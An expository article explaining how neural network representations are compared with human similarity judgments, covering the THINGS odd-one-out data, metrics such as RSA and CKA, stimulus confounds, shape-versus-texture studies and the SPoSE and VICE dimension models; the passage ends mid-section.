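# Explaining and improving the representational alignment of neural networks with human concepts

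## Human similarity judgments and how networks are compared with them

Representational alignment is the degree to which the similarities between things in a neural network's representations match the similarities people judge them to have. A network passes an input, such as a photograph, through successive layers of arithmetic, and training on many examples sets the quantities used in that arithmetic. Each layer produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can run to several thousand. This vector is the network's representation, or embedding, of the photograph at that layer. Two photographs are similar in the network's representation if their vectors are close together, but people often judge the similarity of the same photographs differently.

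Psychologists and computer scientists both study how neural networks and people differ in judging similarity. Psychologists want a model of how people represent real things. For decades they tested theories of categorization on strings of digits and coloured shapes, because nobody had a usable numerical description of something like a photograph of a horse. Researchers can now get one from a neural network. Computer scientists want to know whether the vision systems in everyday use organize the world as people do, and whether those systems would work better if they did. Most of the evidence from both groups concerns photographs of single objects.

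### Representations, similarity structure and human concepts

A single number in a network's vector has no agreed meaning, and networks of different designs may produce vectors of different lengths. Researchers therefore compare the similarity structure, which is the full pattern of which items are close together and which are far apart. For example, a network with 4,096 numbers per image and one with 1,024 both give one similarity for every pair of images, so researchers can compare the two networks pair by pair.

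Human representations are harder to obtain than a network's, because nobody can read a vector out of a person's head. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, use an old idea from psychology, that any complete set of similarities between items implies a representation of those items. Multidimensional scaling places the items as points in space so that similar items lie near each other, and hierarchical clustering arranges them in a tree. Both methods need only behavioural data. Peterson and colleagues also cite earlier evidence against relying on brain recordings, though these might seem more direct. In that work, activity in the human inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, resembled activity in the same region of monkeys more than it resembled people's own similarity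 judgments.

In this research, "human concept" means only the structure inferred from how people compare things, not a dictionary definition. If people reliably group tomatoes with onions and lettuce rather than with cherries, then their concept of a tomato belongs with the vegetables, even though botanists classify tomatoes as fruits.

### Four ways of collecting the judgments

Pairwise rating is the oldest of the common methods. A participant sees two images and rates how similar they are. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, used a scale from 0 to 10 for 120 photographs of animals, which make 7,140 pairs. With ten ratings for each pair, 209 people supplied 71,400 ratings over the internet. The method relies on people being able to put a number on a felt similarity, and on one person's 6 meaning about the same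 as another's. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of images, so 1,854 images, a set size discussed below, would need about 17 million ratings at ten per pair.

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra judges the cat and dog to be more similar to each other than either is to the candelabra. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that the task doesn't require participants to interpret a rating scale in the same way or have conscious access to how similar two things seem to them. However, participants must choose even when none of the images stands out, as with a knife, a table and a candelabra. The third image also affects how a person compares the other two, so someone who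 groups a cat with a dog when the third image is a candelabra may not do so when it is a wolf.

A third method has people arrange images on a computer screen so that the distances between them reflect how alike they are. One drag of the mouse changes an image's distance to every other image, so a single person can cover many pairs. Muttenthaler and colleagues use two data sets of this kind, one with 118 images and one with two sets of 144, each from 20 participants. The method assumes that people can express the similarities on a flat surface, but four things that are all equally unlike one another cannot lie at equal distances on a screen. Researchers usually address this by having people arrange several different subsets and combining the results, which is why the method is called a multi-arrangement task.

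In the fourth method, participants see a central image, the query, surrounded by others. *Towards Learning Image Similarity from General Triplet Labels* (Dondera, 2024) describes two data sets in which participants chose the two images out of eight that were most similar to the query. Each chosen image is then treated as closer to the query than each of the six rejected ones, so one screen yields twelve comparisons, whereas an odd-one-out choice yields two. Participants have to judge all eight images against the query by a consistent standard, and their answers don't show how the eight compare with one another.

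*What does perceived similarity measure?*, a conference abstract comparing eight similarity tasks, reports that the tasks are widely used but that little is known about how they relate to each other or how far they capture one underlying quantity. An alignment score is therefore specific to the task used to obtain it.

### The THINGS data and the noise ceiling

Much of the recent work relies on one collection of odd-one-out choices. Its images come from a database that Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built in *THINGS* to sample everyday objects systematically. They started with about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness and kept the nouns that scored at least 4 out of 5. They then removed by hand words that did not suit a picture of an object, including places, people in particular roles, imaginary creatures and anything recognizable only by its label. After separating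 the different meanings of each word, they had 3,228 candidate concepts. Ten people then typed a name for a photograph of each candidate, and Hebart and colleagues dropped 1,374 concepts because hardly anyone used the expected word. In more than half of these cases, people used a broader word, such as "bird" for "blue jay". The remaining 1,854 concepts have 26,107 photographs in total.

The selection limits what we can learn from the data about human concepts in general. For example, it excludes justice and inflation, as well as doctors, gardens and dragons. The odd-one-out experiments also used only one photograph per concept, so judgments about "dog" were based on a picture of a single dog.

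*Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the set to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. Participants saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. They were asked to attend to the object but given no hint about how to choose. Half of the choices took less than about 2.8 seconds. For the 2023 set, the team collected 5.5 million choices and discarded nearly 15% of them because they came from workers who answered implausibly fast, clicked in repetitive patterns or gave more than three different ages.

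Even so, the 4.70 million choices cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion triplets that the 1,854 images can form. But every pair of images appeared together in at least one triplet, and in about eight on average. To get a full table of similarities, Hebart and colleagues fit a model to these choices and use it to predict the missing ones. They define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people would keep them together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects.

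Three objects drawn at random from such a varied list usually span more than one broad category, so people can settle most triplets by noticing that two of the objects are animals or two are tools. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, therefore treat the THINGS choices as information mainly about global structure (how broad categories are arranged) and much less about local structure (how close neighbours are arranged).

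People disagree about many triplets, so no model can predict every choice. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach. To calculate it, the THINGS researchers collected answers from 25 different people for each of 1,000 random triplets, then averaged the share of answers that went to each triplet's most popular choice. The result in the original data was 67.22%, with a margin of about one percentage point. Random guessing scores 33.3%, so a model with 50% accuracy is roughly halfway between chance and the noise ceiling.

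Hebart and colleagues note that this procedure slightly overestimates the ceiling, because it always counts the most popular answer in the sample, and that answer's lead is partly due to chance. If all 25 people guessed, one of the three images would still get at least nine votes, or 36%. The estimate is at least stable, since the 2023 release reports ceilings between 67.67% and 68.91% for three separate sets of repeated triplets. The researchers also showed some people the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 trials apart. Individuals agreed with themselves far more than with one another, with a corresponding figure of 86.34%. The researchers treat this figure as an upper bound, as some people may have remembered their first answer. Much of the apparent noise in the pooled data probably comes from differences between people.

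### Odd-one-out accuracy

To score a network on these triplets, one needs a measure of how close two vectors are. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors x and y it is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x · y is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Doubling every number in a vector changes the dot product but leaves the cosine as it was.

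Suppose a very small network represents a cat as the vector (4, 3), a dog as (3, 4) and a candelabra as (−3, 4). Each vector has length 5. The dot product of cat and dog is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and dividing by 5×5 gives a cosine of 0.96. The cosine is 0 for cat and candelabra and 0.28 for dog and candelabra. Cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the network's odd one out. If the human participant also picked the candelabra, the triplet counts as a match. Odd-one-out accuracy is the proportion of triplets that match.

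Muttenthaler and colleagues use this definition in both papers. They call the result zero-shot accuracy because computing it involves no training on human data. The vectors normally come from one of the network's last layers, since earlier layers gave lower scores.

Accuracy ignores how clear each decision was. A triplet in which the closest pair wins by a hair counts as much as one in which it wins easily. For many purposes researchers need a rule that turns the three similarities into probabilities, and the standard one is the softmax. Write S(a, b) for the similarity of images a and b. For a triplet of images i, j and k, the probability that a and b are the pair that stays together is

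p(a, b) = exp S(a, b) / [exp S(i, j) + exp S(i, k) + exp S(j, k)].

If the similarities are 2.0 for cat and dog, 0.5 for cat and candelabra, and 0.3 for dog and candelabra, their exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1.35, which add up to 10.39. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives about 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, so the model predicts that about 71% of people will pick the candelabra as the odd one out, 16% the dog and 13% the cat. Adding the same amount to all three similarities would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the similarities.

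A similarity of 2.0 is possible because researchers who fit a model to human choices with this rule use dot products, which have no upper limit. Cosines range only from −1 to 1, so with them the rule could never give a pair a probability above about 0.79, even if two of the vectors were identical and the third pointed in the opposite direction. That is too low for the cat, the dog and the candelabra, where nearly everybody makes the same choice.

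The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.34 if the person picked the candelabra and 2.04 if they picked the cat. The penalty falls smoothly as the similarities improve, so a computer can find better similarities by adjusting them in small steps that reduce it. Accuracy can't guide these steps because it stays the same until the model's predicted choice changes.

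### Representational similarity analysis

Ratings and screen arrangements produce a whole table of similarities, and the matching score for them is representational similarity analysis, or RSA. It takes the table from people and the table from a network for the same images and correlates the two. A made-up case with four images is enough to show the steps. Averaged human judgments might look like this:

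| People | cat | dog | orange | basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| dog | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| orange | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| basketball | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

A network whose vectors depend heavily on colour and shape might give these similarities:

| Network | cat | dog | orange | basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| dog | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
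| orange | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| basketball | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

Each table has six numbers to compare, one per pair of images, because the diagonal only compares each image with itself and the lower half repeats the upper. From most to least similar, the pairs in the human table are cat–dog, orange–basketball, dog–basketball, cat–basketball, cat–orange and dog–orange, which gives them ranks 1 to 6. In the network's table, the same pairs have ranks 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 and 6. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8. Spearman's rank correlation for six items is therefore 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35), or about 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

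Some researchers correlate the similarities themselves instead of their ranks, which gives 0.76 for these tables. Others report the square of this figure, the share of variance explained, which is 0.58 here. Since all three figures describe the same pair of tables, a reader who compares studies has to check which one each paper reports. Some papers also tabulate dissimilarities. For example, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* starts from a table of the judged dissimilarity of every pair among 92 object images, averaged over 16 people. The steps are the same if both tables hold dissimilarities.

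The example also shows how the two scores can differ. Four images make four triplets, and in each the network's closest pair matches the human one, so its odd-one-out accuracy is 100%, but its RSA score is well below 1. The clearest disagreement in the tables is that people find cat and dog the most similar pair, while the network's most similar pair is orange and basketball. These two pairs have no image in common, so they never appear in the same triplet, and odd-one-out accuracy doesn't measure whether the network ranks them in the right order.

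### What representational alignment is not

"Alignment" also appears in "value alignment", the problem of making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people want. By definition, representational alignment has little to do with value alignment. For example, a face-recognition network could perfectly match people's judgments about which faces look alike, and its owner could still use it for surveillance that those people would not accept.

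Error consistency, or making the same mistakes as people, is another distinct property. Studies measure it by having a classifier and a group of people name the same pictures, often distorted ones, and checking whether both get the same ones wrong. This method only works for tasks with correct answers, which similarity judgments don't have. It also leaves most of the similarity structure untested. A classifier can name every picture correctly as long as each class occupies its own region of the space, and Muttenthaler and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper that these regions could be arranged in any way. For example, tabby cats need not be nearer to other cats than to raccoons.

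A third line of research looks for single units, the individual numbers in a layer, that respond to a nameable concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this search. It used images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, such as "lamp", "leg" or "red". For each unit, it marked the places where the unit responded most strongly (its top 0.5% of activity) and measured how much they overlapped with each concept's pixels. A unit with enough overlap counted as a detector for that concept.

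One of their experiments shows how having interpretable units differs from representational alignment. They took a layer of 256 units from a network trained to recognize scenes and rotated its space at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. The layer's ability to tell images apart did not change, since a later layer could undo the rotation. Rotation also preserves all lengths and angles, and therefore all cosine similarities, so odd-one-out accuracy would stay the same. A network can therefore match human similarity structure perfectly even if none of its units corresponds to a nameable concept. It may also have many such units and still organize categories in a way that people would find strange.

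### The first comparison

Peterson and colleagues called the 2016 study of animal photographs the first formal comparison of deep networks with human psychological representations. The study used three image classifiers, all trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. For each pair of animals, the researchers took the dot product of the two vectors from the last layer before the output, then correlated the results with the human ratings. CaffeNet, the oldest and shallowest network, explained 32% of the variance in the ratings, GoogLeNet 35% and VGG16 43%. Hand-designed image features that predate deep learning explained less than 1%.

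This was a respectable result for networks that had never been trained on similarity judgments, and on its own it might have suggested that they were moderately good models of human similarity. The researchers learned more by applying multidimensional scaling and hierarchical clustering to both sets of similarities. In the map drawn from VGG16, zebras lay next to other zebras, much as in the human map. But people's judgments fell into nine clusters that made sense as kinds of animal, grouped under a few major divisions higher up the tree, and much of that upper structure was missing from the network's tree.

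In the follow-up, Peterson and colleagues repeated the comparison with six sets of 120 images, including fruits, vegetables, furniture and automobiles, and 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people. VGG again performed best on every set. Replacing the dot product with ordinary distance made almost no difference, so the choice of formula did not explain the mismatch with human judgments. For the animals, the network's data again lacked the distinct clusters and sensible family tree found in the human data. But the network's features must have contained much of the information, because reweighting them to fit the human ratings restored most of that structure.

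## What an alignment score shows and what it can hide

Peterson and colleagues' reweighting showed that a network can hold more of the information people use than its score suggests. "Aligned with people" can mean that a network contains the information people use, that it weights each piece as people do, or that it derives the information from the picture as people do. A reader can seldom tell from one score which of these is true.

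### A lizard, a dog and a lettuce

Suppose a network represents each object with two numbers, the first for animacy and the second for greenness. A lizard is (1, 3), a dog is (1, 0) and a lettuce is (0, 3). The dot product is 1 for lizard and dog, 9 for lizard and lettuce, and 0 for dog and lettuce. The lizard and the lettuce are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the dog, whereas most people would presumably pick the lettuce.

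Multiplying every greenness value by 0.1 moves the lizard to (1, 0.3) and the lettuce to (0, 0.3) but leaves the dog where it was. The dot product for lizard and dog is still 1, but for lizard and lettuce it drops to 0.09, which makes the lettuce the odd one out. Cosines give the same answers as dot products both before and after the scaling.

This change altered the network's similarity judgment but added no information, since multiplying greenness by 10 would undo it. A classifier that takes these numbers as input could do that through its own weights, so the network might still label every picture as before.

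The example also doesn't specify how a network computes the animacy number. One network might compute it from the outline of a body with a head and legs, and another from patches of fur and scales. If both give 1 for the lizard and the dog and 0 for the lettuce, every similarity score will be the same for both, even though only one of them may compute animacy the way people do.

### Raw scores and fitted scores

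A raw score uses the network's similarities unchanged. For a fitted score, researchers first apply a linear transform chosen to bring the similarities closer to human judgments. The transform multiplies every vector by the same matrix W, so the similarity of two images with vectors x and y becomes (Wx) · (Wy). In the toy case, W leaves animacy unchanged and multiplies greenness by 0.1.

Raw and fitted scores can rank models differently. Suppose network A is the original lizard network, and network B records animacy but not greenness. In a second triplet of lizard, dog and frog, people pick the dog, and A represents the frog as (1, 3). Before fitting, A gets the first triplet wrong and the second right, so its accuracy is 50%. B gets the first right but represents all three animals in the second identically, so its choice there is random and its accuracy averages 67% overall. After fitting,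 A gets both right, but B stays at 67% because multiplication can't produce a greenness value that B never recorded.

Both rankings are valid. The raw score is more useful when a network will be used unchanged, for example to find the pictures nearest to a given one. The fitted score is a better guide to what the network has learned and what an adjustment that takes little computation could bring out.

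Fitting can also reduce the differences between models' alignment scores. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared networks with the human inferotemporal cortex before and after fitting. The fitting first weighted the main directions of variation within each layer, then weighted the layers. After training and fitting, networks with quite different designs all predicted the region's similarity structure well.

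A low correlation between whole tables of similarities may therefore hide a close match on the underlying dimensions, as Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs. They used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated and stretched it to fit a map based on human ratings. The two maps had a correlation of 0.93 on lightness but only 0.32 on red–green hue. When the model's map had ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. Two random extra dimensions would explain only about half a percent of the variance across 360 rocks, so the ratings must have contained information about hue that the smaller map had lost.

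A fitted transform can score well by reproducing accidents of the choices it was fitted to, because it can have so many adjustable values. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has about 16.8 million entries, while the whole THINGS collection has 4.70 million choices. A good score after fitting therefore means little unless it is measured on choices that were not used in the fitting.

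### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is another way to compare two systems on the same images. The researcher shifts each feature so that its average over the images is zero, then tabulates the dot product of every pair of images in each system. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each table read as one long vector. If X and Y hold the centred features, with one row per image, this works out as

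CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's space or doubling all its numbers makes no difference to CKA, but reweighting individual features does. The lizard network and its copy with reduced greenness have a CKA of only 0.43, although either can be recovered exactly from the other. CKA is thus a raw score in the same sense as RSA. Features that vary widely across the images dominate it, so it can overlook a feature with little variation even if people rely on it heavily.

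Davari and colleagues object that CKA can be changed without changing what a network does. Suppose a network represents each image as a single number, so that the CKA between two sets of positions is their squared correlation. The network places two animals at −2 and −1 and two vehicles at 1 and 2, and classifies anything below zero as an animal. If the vehicle at 1 moves to 20, the network still classifies all four images correctly, but the CKA between the old and new positions is 0.26.

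A low CKA can reflect a real change in geometry, which is what CKA was meant to measure, so the mistake seems to lie in reading it as a difference in behaviour. But the score alone doesn't show how the geometry changed, because a single image far from the rest can lower it as much as a wholesale reorganization. Recomputing CKA without a few images would distinguish the two cases.

### Encoding models

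Much of the evidence that networks resemble brains comes from encoding models, which predict brain responses from network features. Researchers record how a neuron, or a voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan), responds to many images. A regression then finds weights w and a constant b that bring w · x + b as close as possible to the response to each image, where x is the network's features for that image. Researchers score the predictions on images left out of the regression.

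An encoding score reveals little about how heavily the network weights its features, because the weights used for prediction are fitted separately by regression. To predict a neuron that tracks greenness, the regression gives the greenness feature a weight of 1 in the original lizard network and 10 in the altered one, and the predictions are identical. Ridge regression, a common version, is a partial exception because it penalizes large weights and so favours features that already vary a lot.

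xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023), a researcher's blog post, recalls that two influential early studies reached the same conclusion by different routes. One used linear regression on recordings from single cells and the other used RSA on brain scans, and both found that deep networks resemble the ventral visual stream, the pathway through which the brain recognizes objects. The agreement is reassuring, though the post argues that both procedures replace a hard question about what it means for a network to be like a brain with a number between 0 and 1.

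Encoding models also ignore any feature the regression can do without. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* tested this on brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. Some network units also respond mainly to one such category. The researchers removed all of these units and refitted the encoding models, then fitted models using only those units. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the brain responses. A high encoding score is therefore poor evidence that a network has counterparts to the brain's specialized regions.

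### Confounds in the images

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues make a different objection, that confounds in the stimuli can produce a high RSA score. For example, a test might use photographs of a dog and a sheep on grass and of a hammer and a spanner on a workbench. Suppose people rate the similarity of the two animals at 0.8, the two tools at 0.8 and every other pair at 0.1. A network that responds only to the background could produce the same ratings, giving a correlation of 1. If the dog is then photographed on the workbench and the hammer on the grass, people who attend to the objects give the same ratings, but the network pairs the dog with the spanner and the sheep with the hammer. The correlation falls to −0.5.

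The researcher could not have detected the problem from the first score. The same objection applies to odd-one-out accuracy, CKA and encoding models, since all of them are computed on a given set of images. It also matters for the THINGS judgments, because each object appears in only one photograph.

It is harder to say how often confounds account for real scores. The crudest ones can't explain everything, since hand-designed image features explained almost nothing in Peterson and colleagues' first study. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort photographs into groups defined by raw pixel statistics, such as brightness and contrast. These networks matched brain responses only weakly. Neither result rules out subtler confounds like fur, foliage or an object's usual setting, which accompany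 real categories in almost any collection of natural photographs.

### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's activity. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also ran the regression the other way, to measure how well neurons recorded in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques predict a network's units. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to SciTechDaily, the study used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other altered forms.

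The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons did much worse at predicting many of the networks' units. The lizard network shows how this can happen. If a brain region tracks only animacy, the network can predict it perfectly, but nothing in the region will predict the network's greenness feature. A test that only predicts the brain from the network would give this network a perfect score, however many unrelated features it had.

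Electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons, so a feature that seems to be missing may exist in cells that nobody recorded. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the results were symmetric, so limited sampling does not by itself create the imbalance. But both monkeys' neurons came from the same region, so the unmatched features may still exist elsewhere in the brain. The result also depended on the number of dimensions in a network's features, its training objective, and its robustness to adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to fool it).

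The method divides a network's units into "common" ones, which the neurons can predict, and "unique" ones, which they can't. The common units also predicted human behaviour better, which makes the imbalance harder to dismiss as a quirk of the recordings.

Other papers have proposed stricter rules for comparing networks with brains. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also maps in both directions, but allows only the kind of transform needed to map one animal's responses onto another's. A more flexible transform could make a network look like a brain even if matching two brains never requires that much flexibility. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that a model's behaviour and internal activity should differ from an individual's no more than individuals differ from one another. Both proposals use the variation between animals as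 the standard, which seems fairer than requiring a perfect score.

### Silhouettes and textures

Researchers can find out how a network recognizes something by separating cues that normally occur together. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University did this with more than 200 networks of many designs, in work published in *iScience* and reported in September 2026. They used 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognizing shapes"). Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed a texture such as fur with no outline, or many small copies of an object packed together, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape.

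None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of performance across all conditions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. Networks trained on images with accompanying text had more human-like scores overall, but lost this advantage when the object's overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged alone.

A network trained on photographs may fail to recognize silhouettes more because they are unfamiliar than because it neglects shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) raised this concern about its own silhouettes and line drawings, then addressed it with more natural-looking images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the one matching the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 17.2% for VGG-16.

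In a follow-up experiment relevant to the same concern, Kato and He filled the outlines of objects and animals with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) lists "crossword puzzle", "window grille" and "chain mail" among the networks' answers for cats and butterflies. These answers all describe a surface covered with small crosses, whereas unfamiliarity alone would more likely produce scattered mistakes.

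The gap between people and networks depends on the test. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a 2026 study, also set shape against texture. When the images had no shading or other depth cues, people identified objects by shape in 87% of trials, while five high-performing networks averaged 35% by shape and 27% by texture. Only the people were told which cue to use, but their accuracy on shape alone exceeded the networks' accuracy on both cues combined. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* overlaid each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, and the older network VGG-19 ranked the shape's name first for only five. The kind of object also mattered, as VGG-19 relied more on shape for artifacts and more on texture for animals.

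All these experiments score the name a network gives, but a wrong name doesn't prove that the network's representation lacks the shape. The representation may contain the shape but give it too little weight to affect the answer, as with animacy in the original lizard network. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of images for testing networks on classic psychology experiments, includes a test that measures the similarity of representations directly. It uses pairs of drawings in which each drawing contains the segments missing from the other. People hardly notice the difference, so a network that handles shape as they do should represent the two drawings very similarly in at least one hidden layer.

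Neural networks are not inherently weak on shape, either. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* that networks trained with a visual-spatial objective predict how people infer the three-dimensional shape of objects. Earlier models had performed worse than people at this task for decades, though it is a different ability from naming a silhouette.

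### Checks for an alignment claim

A claim based on a fitted score needs to be tested on images that were not used in the fitting. Holding out triplets is not enough, because the same photograph can appear in thousands of them. A transform may learn where to put a particular picture of a candelabra and then do well on new triplets that include it, without learning anything that applies to other objects.

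Testing on a second data set can reveal weaknesses that the first one misses. A network may score well on random THINGS triplets, which mostly test broad categories, but poorly match human judgments about which animals resemble each other. Peterson and colleagues' animal photographs would expose this. It also helps if the second data set was collected differently, because a network that matches both odd-one-out choices and direct ratings is less likely to have scored well only because of the task.

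However, new photographs of the same kind will usually contain the same confounds, so a claim about how a network processes images also needs controlled stimuli. The best stimuli change one thing and have a known effect on people. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, for example, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes to disrupt their overall configuration while preserving local features. This made the animals harder for people to recognize but had little effect on the networks. A score averaged over ordinary animal pictures would not have shown this difference.

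An alignment score also depends on the choice of layer. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that the standard procedure assumes one layer corresponds to one brain area, even though modern networks have far more layers than the visual stream has known areas. A researcher who tries 50 layers and reports the best will also benefit from luck. Mehta and Bonner avoided this by choosing the layer on 370 of the THINGS concepts and computing the score on the other 1,484. They also scored untrained networks, and one of these matched recordings from the macaque's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input, better than any of the trained networks did.

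## Explaining the gap through interpretable dimensions

A low alignment score doesn't show which properties a network neglects and which it overrates. The lizard network was easy to diagnose because its two numbers were labeled animacy and greenness. For real objects, researchers first need to find out which properties people use, and asking people directly gives incomplete answers. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone listing an animal's properties may forget to say that it is an animal but mention that it is found in Florida. Odd-one-out choices avoid this problem because, as the commentary *How the mind sees the world* notes, they don't require anyone to describe a property in words.

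### Recovering dimensions from choices

SPoSE (Sparse Positive object Similarity Embedding) recovers dimensions from the choices alone. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* introduced the approach in 2019, and Hebart and colleagues used it in 2020 to describe the 1,854 THINGS objects with 49 dimensions.

SPoSE gives each object a vector of non-negative numbers, measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product of their vectors, and predicts choices with the softmax rule. Suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for fire. If a cat and a dog are both (1.4, 0) and a candelabra is (0, 1.5), the dot product is 1.96 for the cat and dog and 0 for the other two pairs. The model predicts that 78% of people will pick the candelabra as the odd one out.

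In practice the numbers start out random and the dimensions have no names. A computer adjusts all the numbers together to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ Σ |xᵢⱼ|, with every xᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of object i on dimension j. The first sum adds up the usual penalty over all the human choices. Whenever someone keeps the cat and the dog together, it pushes up their values on the dimensions they share. The second sum penalizes every value above zero, so a value stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Researchers set the weight of this penalty, λ, by trying several weights and keeping the one that best predicts choices left out of the fitting. Most values end up close to zero, and for any one object, between 6 and 11 dimensions account for most of the predictive accuracy.

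These constraints also make the dimensions meaningful. Without them, one could rotate the whole space without changing any dot product. A rotation by 45 degrees would move the cat to about (1, 1) and the candelabra to about (−1.1, 1.1). The predictions would stay the same, but each dimension would mix animals with fire. The ban on negative values rules out this rotation because it would give the candelabra a value of −1.1. The penalty also discourages it because the cat's values would add up to 2 instead of 1.4.

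Researchers interpret a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it. Hebart and colleagues found that people could label most dimensions coherently. Some were categories such as food, and others described function (tools), material (metal or wood) or appearance (a coarse pattern).

### How many dimensions to keep

SPoSE sets the number of dimensions by dropping those with too few sizeable values, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and it has no rule for when to stop fitting. Its penalty also assumes that values become steadily rarer as they get larger, but when Muttenthaler and colleagues plotted the values on the two most important dimensions, they found a spike at zero and a broad spread above it.

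Their alternative, Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE), keeps the dot products and the softmax but estimates each value as a bell curve whose standard deviation expresses uncertainty. Before fitting the data, VICE assumes that each value comes from either a narrow bell curve around zero (the "spike") or a wide one (the "slab"). A dimension can therefore be irrelevant to most objects without the model shrinking its values for the few where it matters.

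The uncertainty determines which dimensions to keep. A value with a mean of 0.5 has a 99% chance of being above zero if its standard deviation is 0.2, but an 84% chance if its standard deviation is 0.5. For each dimension, VICE counts the objects for which this chance is at least 95%, with a correction for testing many objects at once, and removes the dimension if there are five or fewer. Fitting stops when the number of remaining dimensions hasn't changed for 500 passes through the data.

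On the full set of 1.46 million choices, VICE predicted people's choices about as well as SPoSE (63.8% against 63.7%, with a ceiling of 67.3%). But it needed only 44 dimensions on average instead of 52, and its dimensions were more stable. Over 20 random starts, 87% of them reappeared with a correlation above 0.8, compared with 81% of SPoSE's. VICE's advantage was larger with little data. When both models had only 5% of the choices, VICE still did much better than guessing, while SPoSE did barely better.

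The number of dimensions varies between studies, so 44 should not be read as the number of concepts people have for objects. VICE later found 68 dimensions for the same 1,854 objects in the larger set of 4.70 million choices, presumably because more data reveals weaker dimensions. Different items also give different dimensions. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 for photographs of 200 materials, and *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports 50 for 1,388 nouns shown without pictures. The dimensions also depend on the participants. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that theirs were online workers in the United States, and that a chef might sort food differently.

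### Which human dimensions networks capture

VICE learns a separate vector for each object, so it can't represent a new photograph. However, it can sort the existing triplets by the probable reason for each choice. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues used it this way to find out where networks go wrong. They kept only the triplets for which VICE predicted the human choice correctly, so that a perfect network could score 100%. They then assigned each triplet to one of 45 dimensions. If people paired objects a and b, the triplet went to the dimension j with the largest sum xₐⱼ + x_bⱼ. For example, a triplet in which people paired a cat with a dog would normally go to an animal dimension.

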